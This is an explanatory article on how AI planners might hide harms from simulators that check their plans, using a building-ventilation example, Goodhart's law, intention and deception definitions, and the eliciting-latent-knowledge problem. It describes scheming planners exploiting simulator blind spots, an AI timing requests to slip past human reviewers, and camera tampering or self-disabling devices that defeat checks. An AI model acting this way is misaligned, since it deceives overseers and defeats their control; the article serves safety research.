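# Deliberate concealment of harm from the simulators that check AI plans

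## How plans are checked in simulation, and what the planner is assumed to want

Simulation-based plan checking is a way to supervise an AI system by testing its plans in a simulator before anyone carries them out. One component, the planner, writes a plan, such as a heating schedule or a sequence of robot movements. The plan is then run in the simulator to predict its effects, which is called a preview. A person or a program compares the prediction with a specification, which is a list of unacceptable outcomes, and approves or rejects the plan. Engineers have long previewed their own designs this way, but the method becomes a question of AI safety when nobody can vouch for the aims of the system that wrote the plan.

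A harmful plan can pass a simulated check by accident. When a planner searches through many candidate plans, it sometimes settles on one that looks good only because the simulator is wrong about it. This is called simulator exploitation, and it doesn't require the planner to know about the error. In deliberate concealment, the planner chooses or shapes a plan because its harm will not show in the simulation.

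### From proposal to execution

The full sequence is proposal, simulation, judgement, approval and execution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version as a short program. A policy, the component that picks actions, proposes one. A world model, which is a simulator learned from data, predicts the next ten steps. A verifier then checks the constraints and estimates the risk. If it finds a hard violation, it substitutes a safe action. If it is uncertain, a human decides. Otherwise the action goes ahead with no human involved, and the program logs both what the policy proposed and what the system did. This last branch is the weak one, because a harm goes straight to execution if it leaves no trace in the ten predicted steps and the verifier cannot detect it from the action itself.

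Other designs check a whole plan at once. The verifier in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) makes a temporary copy of the world's current state and works through the plan on the copy. For each action, it tests the preconditions, applies the effects and runs a logical reasoner to derive what else would then be true. If any object falls under a listed unsafe condition, the verifier rejects the plan and returns the details of the violation. Each action has one fixed effect in this scheme, and a state counts as unsafe only if someone has listed it. The same routine works for software. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that gets a prediction of the resulting page before it clicks a purchase button, and changes its plan if that page shows an unintended charge.

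One source for splitting these steps among separate components is Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model. Drexler proposed something closer to an organisation than to the single agent, common in writing on AI risk, that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts. In his model, generative models produce many different plans in response to a prompt, and most are discarded. Diverse critics help to select among the rest. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Since other components have to act on the plan, the planner must write it in a form they can interpret, and Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. He also notes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so an arbitrarily capable system could fill any of these roles, including the planner's.

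Drexler asks for evaluation in general. David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, added the simulator in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which separates learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that he took the name and many of the high-level ideas from Drexler. In his draft, AI services help people to build a formal model of the world and to state in its language what they want and what they want to avoid. Reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, searches for a policy that does well in the model, and a verified simulator looks for ways that policy could go wrong. Stakeholders read reports on the result and decide whether to deploy it. In March 2024 Dalrymple called the draft largely outdated and pointed readers to his new programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research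 and Invention Agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as rewritten in May 2026, its present director, Nora Ammann, judges timely international consensus on such a checking workflow less likely than before and shifts the focus to verification tools, with cybersecurity as their first application.

### Simulators, world models and digital twins

A simulator is any executable model that predicts a plan's effects. Its builders may start from physical equations, hand-written rules, recorded data or learned components (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). A world model is a simulator trained on data to predict what follows from an action. Some world models predict only a compressed internal state and produce nothing a person could inspect. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator can carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas the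 validity of a learned one depends on what its training data covered and how well it generalises beyond that data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that world models spare engineers the manual work of modelling each new scene but come without formal guarantees.

A digital twin is a simulator that uses live data to stay in step with one particular physical system. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) adds that information must also flow back from the twin to decisions about that system. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) distinguishes related terms by how data flow between the simulator and the real system. A digital model has no automatic link to the real system, while a digital shadow receives data automatically but sends nothing back. The categories overlap in practice, and a twin may well contain a world model.

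Digital twins of buildings are a good example of this arrangement. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of use. At first the twin only monitors and diagnoses. Later it also forecasts conditions and suggests new temperature settings, which the building's existing management system applies through its ordinary control loops. Live data keep the twin accurate only for the quantities it tracks, not for any it leaves out.

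### A building with damp walls

Suppose an AI planner schedules heating and ventilation for a large building. A digital twin uses readings from thermometers and energy meters to predict each room's temperature and the building's energy use. The specification rules out cold rooms, overspending and damage to the building. The twin has no variable for moisture in the walls.

Such a twin would not be a strange piece of engineering. The simplest control model of a room in the review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues is a single equation:

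$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + H_{\text{plant}} + H_{\text{indoor}} + H_{\text{sun}}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the room temperature, $T_{\text{out}}$ the temperature outdoors, $C$ the room's capacity to store heat and $R$ the resistance of the walls and windows to heat flow. The three $H$ terms are heat from the heating and ventilation plant, from people and equipment, and from the sun. The equation has no term for water. That omission is sensible for a controller that has to hold a temperature, and the National Academies recommend making a twin "fit for purpose", with its level of detail and measured outputs chosen to suit the decision at hand. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses a twin built for comfort and energy bills to rule out damage.

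A planner would cut the ventilation because bringing in less cold outdoor air saves heat. The plant mixes fresh outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, then heats the mixture. Say it is 0 °C outside, the returning air is at 21 °C and the rooms need air supplied at 25 °C. With 30 per cent fresh air, the mixture starts at 14.7 °C and needs 10.3 degrees of heating. With 10 per cent, it starts at 18.9 °C and needs 6.1. For the same flow of air and the same room temperature, the heating coil delivers about 41 per cent less heat. The preview correctly shows this saving. But the fresh air also removed water vapour that people, kitchens and cleaning release indoors, and much of that vapour now stays inside.

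The example's numbers are made up, but low ventilation does raise relative humidity and favour mould, according to *Latest Trends in Pollutant Accumulations at Threatening Levels in Energy-Efficient Residential Buildings*. *Environmental Sustainability and Mold Hygiene in Buildings* describes how facilities managers at a university in Hong Kong tried to save energy by cutting the air conditioning in some laboratories from 24 hours a day to 18 or fewer, and several cases of mould contamination followed. Automatic controllers make related mistakes. *MPC for Energy Efficient HVAC Control with Humidity and Latent Heat Considerations* (2019) looked at predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly simulates ahead and picks the best action. On a spring or summer night, a controller with no humidity in its model took in slightly cooler outside air as free cooling and pushed indoor humidity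 above the permitted level. This controller took in too much outside air, while the example has too little, but in both cases the model leaves out humidity.

### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a harm that the simulator does not represent, predicts wrongly, or misses because the simulation ends too early. Any of these can occur in the building.

Moisture is an unmodelled variable in the twin as described, so two schedules that lead to the same temperatures and energy use get the same verdict, whatever they do to the walls. More accurate thermometers would not help. Learned simulators can acquire this fault without anyone choosing it, because training compresses what the model keeps. Wang and colleagues warn that when a feature is irrelevant to reward, the score the system learns to raise, that is not evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

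Suppose the twin does have a moisture variable, fitted to ten years of records from a building whose ventilation never dropped below one-fifth fresh air. If the planner proposes one-tenth, the twin still returns a figure for the walls, but it has to extrapolate beyond its records and may make a badly wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues stress that coverage is a matter of actions as much as situations, since a dataset can hold many observations of a scene but very few outcomes of the particular action a planner wants to try there. A model's average accuracy can look excellent despite such gaps.

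The third possibility is that the horizon is too short. Suppose the moisture model is correct, but the preview covers two days and the walls take two months to become damp enough for mould to grow. The preview misses the harm even though every value it predicts is right. A longer preview could reach the harm but may predict it wrongly. In a step-by-step simulation, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors can build up.

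The plan also passes if the twin correctly predicts wet walls but nobody has listed damp or damage as unacceptable. This is a different fault, a gap in the specification, and a person who looks at the full output could still notice the damp. If the twin has a blind spot, the output doesn't show the damp at all.

### The assumption about the planner

How much a simulator's blind spot matters depends partly on the planner's abilities and aims. Tests of previews deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about the planner while trusting the simulator, the judge and the executor. Trust here means that the simulator runs the model its builders gave it, the judge applies the specification as written, the executor carries out the approved plan and nothing more, and none of them is working for the planner. The simulator may still be inaccurate. The planner may be more capable than the other components,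 may know how they work and where they fail, and may want its harmful plan approved. "Want" means that the planner tends to select plans that do the harm and pass the check, and implies nothing about an inner life. The planner can't rewrite the simulator or reach the controls directly, so it can act only through the plan.

Dalrymple's designs divide trust in a similar way. In *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the ARIA thesis, teams of humans audit the mathematical models, which serve as the "root of trust". Powerful AI searches for proofs, and a separate, formally verified program checks them. How much a proof guarantees depends on how well the audited model covers reality.

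None of the powers granted to the planner is far-fetched. Drexler already allows for a very capable one. The planner could learn about the simulator during training, since in Dalrymple's draft the policy learns by trial and error inside the same model later used to check it. It could also learn from rejections. If the verifier returns the details of each violation so that an honest planner can repair its plan, a dishonest planner can use those details to learn what the verifier catches.

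The planner's hostile purpose is usually called scheming, which means that an AI hides its aims from its overseers as a strategy for achieving them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for this behaviour, gives three conditions that make it possible. The system has goals its developer did not intend, it pursues them consistently across many situations, and it knows enough about its own position, including how people evaluate it, to act on that knowledge. For the building's planner, the last condition would include knowing that every schedule is checked in a twin that does not model moisture.

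This assumption is a worst case for testing safeguards and does not describe present models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests, but said the company had no evidence that the models then deployed could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. Drexler expects planning models to take their goals from prompts, but still wants threat models to allow for dangerous agents. The reason to assume a hostile planner is that results obtained with an ordinary one do not carry over to it. Wang and colleagues state as a rule that a defence's success against random corruption is no evidence of how it will perform against an adversary that adapts to it. However, a preview that fails against a hostile planner may still be well worth running on an ordinary one.

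An ordinary planner can also be dangerous, because a hard search for plans that pass a safety check will probe the check for gaps even if the planner isn't trying to find them. A commenter on davidad's draft observed that anything able to find a policy satisfying the safety theorem "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

Suppose two planners control the building in turn. The first looks for the cheapest schedule that keeps the rooms warm and finds that cutting the fresh air saves the most. It has no information about moisture, and the walls grow damp as a side effect. The second wants to damage the building. It has studied the digital twin, knows that the twin doesn't model moisture, and picks the same schedule because the damp won't show up in the simulation. Both planners close the same dampers, the twin predicts the same temperatures for both, and the judge approves both schedules.

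## Conceptual analysis of exploited error and deliberate concealment

The judge can't tell the building's two planners apart by studying their schedule, because they differ only in how they chose it. A plan with a hidden harm can reach the judge in four ways, and in each of them the walls can end up damp even though the preview showed no problem.

### Four routes to the same damp walls

A plan may be harmful by chance. A planner that drafts only one schedule, or picks one at random from those that pass, may get one that wets the walls. The selection did not favour damp, so the next draw is as likely to be drier than average as wetter.

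A search can also drift towards a harm that it doesn't represent. For example, the schedules that the cost-cutting planner ranks highest by predicted saving lead to more damp than the rest. This is simulator exploitation, called "blind search" here, and researchers have measured it in many planners that had no intent to deceive.

Another planner might predict the damp but be indifferent to it, ranking schedules only by their savings. It would submit the same schedule even if the twin showed wet walls, although the judge would then reject it. The twin's blind spot therefore lets the plan pass without affecting the planner's choice.

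In deliberate concealment, the planner makes its choice partly because of the blind spot, and would have chosen differently if it had expected the damp to show. It doesn't have to want the damage. A saboteur does, but a corner-cutter also has reason to prefer hidden damp, because it gains only from savings that the judge approves.

### Intending a harm and merely foreseeing it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would make some other course of action just as good. In simplified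 notation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{\,Y\text{ as under }\pi}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ is an alternative it could have followed and $U$ is its utility. On the right-hand side the agent follows the alternative, but the outcomes $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the inequality, which keeps side-effects out of $Y$. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

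Suppose the building's planner has three schedules to choose from. Turning the heating off at night saves 12 units, but the twin shows cold rooms and the judge rejects the plan. Cutting the fresh air saves 10 and makes the walls damp, which the twin does not show. An ordinary schedule saves 6 and does no harm. The corner-cutter's utility is the saving if the judge approves and zero otherwise, so it cuts the fresh air. If the walls were certain to get damp anyway, the ordinary schedule would still be worth only 6 to it, less than the 10 from cutting the fresh air, so it does not intend the damp. If approval were guaranteed, turning off the heating would be worth 12, more than 10, so it intends the approval. A saboteur whose only utility comes from damp walls would find the ordinary schedule just as good if the damp were guaranteed, so it intends the damp.

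Blind search cannot intend the damp, because its model does not include moisture. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes only outcomes that its own model of the world treats as effects of its decision. Lawyers would be less lenient with the indifferent planner and the corner-cutter, because the legal notion of indirect intent also covers side-effects that the agent foresees as almost certain.

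A planner can also deserve blame for a harm it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness starts with how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative would have, then reduces that figure if the alternative was more costly. Suppose cutting the airflow raises the chance of mould from 0.1 to 0.7, a difference of 0.6. If the ordinary schedule's extra cost is one-tenth of $N$, where $N$ sets how far cost counts as an excuse, the blame is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. The probabilities need not be the agent's own. A doctor who never read the warning on a drug is judged by what he would have known if he had read it, and the same reasoning applies to engineers who leave moisture out of a digital twin meant to rule out damage.

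These verdicts depend on which variables the analyst puts in the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a trolley case in which hitting one man stops the trolley before it kills five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends only the hit, but if one variable covers both, that person intends the death. To judge whether a planner meant to damage the walls, the analyst therefore needs a model that includes the walls.

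### Deceiving the judge

A definition of deception captures what is wrong with the corner-cutter's conduct, even though the intended result is the approval and not the damp. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition, which Ward had developed with other colleagues. An agent deceives a target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the agent does not believe it. To believe a proposition, in this behavioural sense, is to act as one would after observing that it was true, and to be disposed to act differently after observing that it was false.

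Their example is a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an enemy wants to attack only a weak one. The army gains 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The enemy sees only whether the army defends or retreats, and attacks if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 1 if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so it bluffs by defending. If it were certain to escape attack, it would retreat and get 3, which shows that it bluffs to prevent the attack.

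In the building example, the target is the judge and the proposition is that the schedule leaves the walls undamaged. The judge approves the schedule just as it would after seeing dry walls, and it would have refused after seeing wet ones, so it believes the proposition, which is false. The corner-cutter knows the proposition is false and intends the judge to approve, so it deceives the judge, though it doesn't intend any damage. The indifferent planner doesn't deceive the judge, because it made its choice without considering what the judge would decide.

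Read literally, the definition has the awkward result that blind search counts as a deceiver. A search that optimizes for approved savings also intends the approval, because it would turn off the heating if approval were guaranteed. It also doesn't believe that the walls will stay dry, because it has no dispositions about walls. It therefore meets all three conditions. To distinguish exploited error from concealment, the last condition must be strengthened to require that the planner believes the walls will be damaged.

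### Goodhart's law with and without an adversary

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a preview, the measure is the predicted outcome and the goal is the real one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between measure and goal.

The regressional, extremal and causal variants can all occur without an opponent. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for favourable noise. In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal fails, as when the planner proposes less fresh air than any in the twin's records. In the causal variant, an intervention destroys a correlation. Suppose low heating bills went with dry walls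 in past records because mild weather produced both. Closing the dampers to cut the bill would then break the pattern.

In the adversarial variant, an agent with other goals selects states while knowing which measure the regulator, here the judge, will use to select among them. Manheim and Garrabrant give a model in which the regulator's measure is its goal plus an error, $M_R = G_R + X$. The agent, which wants $G_A$, selects for the product $M_A = G_A \cdot X$. If $X$ is independent noise centred on zero, $M_A$ is uncorrelated with $G_A$ across all states, because the error is negative as often as it is positive. Once the regulator keeps only states with a high $M_R$, the remaining errors are mostly positive, so $M_A$ becomes correlated with $G_A$ and therefore useful to the agent.

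*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that its definition refers to agents while the regressional and extremal definitions are statistical. The mismatch is real, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an adversary works by producing or worsening the other effects. The twin has no special adversarial kind of error. But a single damp schedule looks the same whichever planner picked it, so a category that separates the building's two planners has to include what the planner knew and wanted.

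### The optimizer's curse, with numbers for the building

Search tends to select plans that the simulator overrates, even when the simulator is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who makes unbiased estimates of several options and picks the highest. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated.

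*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook illustration in which every option is worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 with three options and by about 2 with 30. The overestimate shrinks slowly as the options' true values move apart, since an option can then rank first because it is actually better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the average overestimate at 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one unit apart. The original paper had reported 0.22 because of a simulation mistake.

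Now let the building's planner score 1,000 schedules. Each has a predicted saving $S$ and a hidden damp $D$, both measured in standard deviations from the average and both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3:

$$D = 0.3\,S + \sqrt{1-0.3^2}\;Z$$

$Z$ is the part of the damp that is unrelated to saving. Blind search picks the schedule with the largest saving without using $Z$, so $Z$ averages zero for the chosen schedule. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24 on average, so the expected damp is $0.3 \times 3.24 \approx 0.97$.

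A saboteur can do far more damage with the same list by taking the 100 schedules with the largest savings, any of which the judge would approve, and submitting the dampest. These 100 have an average saving of about 1.75 and so an average damp of 0.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.96. The largest of 100 normal values lies about 2.51 standard deviations above their mean, so the submitted schedule has a damp of about $0.53 + 0.96 \times 2.51 \approx 2.9$.

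| How the planner picks from 1,000 schedules | Expected damp, correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest predicted saving | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Dampest of the 10 best-scoring | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Dampest of the 100 best-scoring | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Blind search does harm on average only if saving and damp are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, it leaves the walls drier than a random choice would. The saboteur can do harm without any correlation, as long as damp varies among the schedules that score well. However, its schedule has a lower predicted saving, about 1.9 instead of 3.24. A judge who sees the whole list and insists on the top scorer brings the expected damp back to 0.97, provided the saboteur did not write the list.

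In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls the highest estimates down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat for this reason, and finds the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. A judge who knew the correlation in the building could expect damp of 0.3 times the saving and be right on average about schedules found by blind search. For the saboteur's schedule, the same judge would expect about 0.6, but the actual damp would be 2.9. The correction works only if nobody has selected on damp. In practice, a judge whose twin has no moisture variable wouldn't know the correlation.

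Blind search looks fairly harmless under the normal distribution, where even a million schedules would raise its expected damp only to about 1.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, or how often that gap is extremely large. Long tails favour what they call the strong form of the law, in which pushing the measure further makes the goal worse rather than just failing to improve it. If a few cheap schedules would rot the building, a hard enough search could find them without any malice.

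### A counterfactual test

The definitions of intention suggest an experiment. Researchers could add moisture to the twin, list damp walls in the specification and run the planner again. They could then measure the new schedule's effects, including those on things the twin still leaves out. The harm may disappear or move to another unmodelled variable.

The indifferent planner resubmits the damp schedule, and the judge rejects it. The judge also rejects the damp schedules that blind search finds, so blind search settles on the cheapest one that still passes. A saboteur looks for another harm that the twin doesn't model, such as switching the compressors on and off so often that they wear out early. If wear is uncorrelated with savings, blind search produces average wear, while a saboteur choosing among 100 good schedules can find one with wear about 2.5 standard deviations above average.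 Blind search would produce wear that high by chance about six times in 1,000, so a harm that stays large but shifts to something else the twin doesn't model is evidence of concealment.

That calculation holds only if the tester decided beforehand to look at wear. A tester who examines 100 independent unmodelled variables and reports the worst will find one at about 2.5 even after blind search, which is the optimizer's curse again, now affecting the tester. As a control, the tester can run a simple search with no knowledge of the building on the same twin, and check whether the suspect planner's schedules do more hidden harm than the control's. Either way, the tester needs a way to detect harms that the twin misses, such as a richer model kept from the planner or measurements in the real building. The added variable must also track the moisture itself, since some predictors give the same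 reading for real and faked success.

Even with a control, innocent search moves to new errors. Once the damp schedules are gone, it exploits whichever remaining omission saves the most energy. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a similar formal result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, that leaving some of people's preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once resources are used optimally. If compressor wear also has a correlation of 0.3 with saving, blind search reaches 0.97 on wear as well. A harm that moves is therefore weak evidence of concealment by itself. The size of the harm is stronger evidence, and so is any saving that the planner gave up to produce it.

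A planner that knows about the test can also submit a harmless schedule when moisture appears in the twin, then wait. The harm disappears, just as it would if an honest planner had learned that people care about damp, so a clean result doesn't rule out deliberate concealment.

Ward and colleagues met a related difficulty with the language model GPT-4. Their behavioural test fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. The test works well for a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin always lay at the far end. When other researchers put a coin right in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so collecting coins was not its aim. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.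 Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model recognise what it was translating, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Adding moisture to a twin could likewise change a planner's behaviour by giving it its first evidence that moisture matters.

The tester can remove part of this confusion by changing only what the planner expects the judge to see. In both runs the planner learns that damp walls are harmful, and in one it also learns that the twin will show them. An honest planner avoids damp both times, and blind search makes the same choice in each run because it can't use the information. A planner that avoids damp only when it expects the damp to show is choosing by visibility. This test therefore separates the corner-cutter from blind search. Adding moisture to the twin would not, because both would then move to the cheapest schedule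 that passes. The test still fails if the planner recognises the experiment.

### Deception that no part of the system aims at

Each planner so far either had concealment among its reasons or did not. A thought experiment from the AI safety literature is harder to classify. An AI designs experiments for a laboratory run by people, and its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought that resembles deceiving them. It notices that long, unfamiliar sets of instructions bring long delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI's training stops it from pursuing that thought.

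A monitoring process inside the AI detects that the line of thought has stalled and tries a general remedy, restating the problem in another form. It represents the laboratory as an abstract network, in which some of the numbers stand for how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. The AI uses the same format for strategy games and network routing, where the blocks have never applied. A routine search finds that the quickest path is to send a dozen small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has got round its reviewers, although each step was ordinary, useful problem-solving.

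The argument is that deception is useful to the AI because getting past the reviewers serves its goal. This is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at finding useful facts may find it by a route that nobody blocked. Critics reply that an AI might also have a strong and stable aim of being honest, and would then use the same ingenuity to notice and avoid accidental deception. Defenders doubt that training would produce such an aim, because "avoid deception" is a vaguer target than a concrete engineering task. The story is deliberately fanciful and does not show how likely the outcome is.

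Whether a planner represents concealment internally affects how anyone would look for it. A building planner might treat rejections as delays and learn to avoid whatever causes them, with no component that represents hiding damp. An inspector who searched its internals for a plan to deceive would find none. The behavioural definitions can still apply, because they concern how the whole system responds when outcomes or observations change. If the planner's schedules change whenever the damp becomes visible, the system as a whole is choosing them by whether the damp can be seen.

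### Whether the intent matters

Whether harm was concealed deliberately does not matter when deciding on a single plan, since the walls are equally wet in every case. A judge who knows that a schedule will rot the building should reject it without asking about motives, and a guarantee that covered every possible plan would cover a saboteur's too. Intent is also hard to prove, as the weaknesses of the counterfactual test show.

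The case for caring about intent is that the remedies differ. Blind search does harm because score and damage are correlated, so weakening the correlation helps. If better modelling reduces the correlation from 0.3 to zero, blind search's expected damp falls from 0.97 to zero, while the saboteur's falls only from 2.9 to 2.5. Searching ten schedules instead of 1,000 also helps, reducing blind search's expected damp from 0.97 to about 0.46.

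Measures against concealment change what the planner knows or what it gains. People can withhold the details of the check from the planner, or stop it from choosing freely among good plans. Sahbane and colleagues tested another approach, training an agent without any influence over the target's decision. The agent then learned to act honestly in the war game, but it learned nothing useful in a second game, where influencing the target was the only way to earn any reward. A building planner trained this way would still have a reason to cut the fresh air, though none to hide the resulting damp from the judge.

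Some measures, such as detailed explanations of each rejection, help in one case and hurt in the other. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about learned simulators in general. They hold that working out what went wrong requires separating failures without an attacker from deliberate manipulation.

The cause also affects how many other schedules need to be rechecked when a problem is found. Suppose an inspector traces damp behind a wall to an approved schedule. If the planner was exploiting an error, the other schedules that saved money by cutting fresh air need to be rechecked. If it was concealing harm, every schedule it ever submitted needs to be checked for problems the twin leaves out.

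## Theory of what a simulation can fail to reveal

The building's digital twin has no moisture variable, so no query could reveal damp walls. A learned simulator can fail in another way. It may have to compute that a plan does harm in order to predict accurately, and still output a prediction that omits the harm. The simulator then contains the missing fact. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has been looking for a way to extract such facts since 2021.

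Game theorists have studied a related problem, in which an agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation or the real world. They have worked out how far repeated tests can restrain such an agent and how easily that restraint disappears.

### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner needs an AI to operate it. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search looks for actions that will get a high rating. The search is the planner, the predictor is the simulator and the people are the judge.

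An action sequence can get a high rating by stopping the thief, but also by letting the thief replace the diamond with a fake or by interfering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The owner can't follow the actions and sees only the footage. Even a search with no hostile purpose may select a sequence that fools the camera if that is easier than stopping the thief.

The predictor's calculation may nevertheless include the decisive fact. Suppose the plan freezes the camera's picture just before the thief walks in. To predict the later frames correctly, the predictor has to calculate that the picture will stay frozen, since a working camera would show an empty pedestal. Its calculation must therefore differ from the one it would make if the diamond were safe. But its output is a video, and a frozen picture looks just like an undisturbed diamond. Getting a model to report such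 facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. "Knowledge" here means only that the fact is used in the calculation.

The building could have this problem if its owners replaced the twin with a world model trained to predict every sensor reading, including that of one moisture sensor in a wall. A schedule that blows warm air over the sensor would keep its reading low while the rest of the wall got wet. Evaporating water takes heat, so the model might need to track the water to predict the heating bill. There is knowledge of the water to elicit only if the model does track it, and it may be able to predict its sensors well enough without doing so. An honest answer also wouldn't help if the model is mistaken about the walls, or if its simulation stops before they get wet.

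### Training a simulator to answer questions

The obvious remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Developers can train the reporter on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the predicted footage. The two give the same answer unless the footage would fool a person, which is when the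 owner most needs the truth. If people mislabel some training cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry and prove theorems about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the AI's own model of the world. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator, because an honest answer would lose reward wherever the evaluator is wrong. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. For example, an engineer might label a set of short programs as correct or faulty and get every label right. An AI trained on those labels could learn either to recognise correct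 code or to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference would show only when a fault was too subtle for the engineer to find.

The result for the perfect evaluator shows that training *may* go wrong, but not how likely this is. It assumes that training does not favour any of the AIs that perform optimally over the others, whereas real training might favour the honest one. It also does not rule out success by methods that examine the AI's internals as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues make the developers' task easier than it would really be by assuming that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables. A very capable simulator might have no single quantity that corresponds to "damp".

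### More sensors and more experiments

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers adding extra sensors, such as cameras, whose readings the predictor isn't trained to predict but are shown to the people who label the training cases. This would expose some tampering, but a human simulator could learn to predict the extra readings too, and then report what a person would conclude from all the sensors.

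Another proposal is for a second AI to design an experiment that would show if something is wrong, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is really empty. But an experiment can also create false evidence of tampering, so the judge would have to consider how many steps it takes to make a room look suspicious. Suppose that tampering for $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo. Exposing 200 steps of tampering would take 10 steps, and exposing 2,100 would take 200. Faking the signs of tampering in an untouched room might take little more than 100, so the room with 2,100 steps of tampering would look safer than the untouched one.

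The judge could also compare a plan with slight variations on it, hoping that some of them tamper clumsily enough to be seen. A planner could defeat this by first installing a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any variation would then lead to no tampering. ARC says these cases are possible but doesn't claim that they are likely. They matter more when a planner is deliberately concealing harm than when a plan comes from blind search, because a planner that knows about a check can prepare for it.

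### A good prediction for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking why the simulator predicts a good outcome. Researchers would start with cases in which nobody tampered with anything and the simulator correctly showed the diamond staying put. They would find an explanation, in terms of the simulator's internal workings, of why it makes that prediction. For each new plan, they would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, they would flag the plan, even without knowing what the tampering was.

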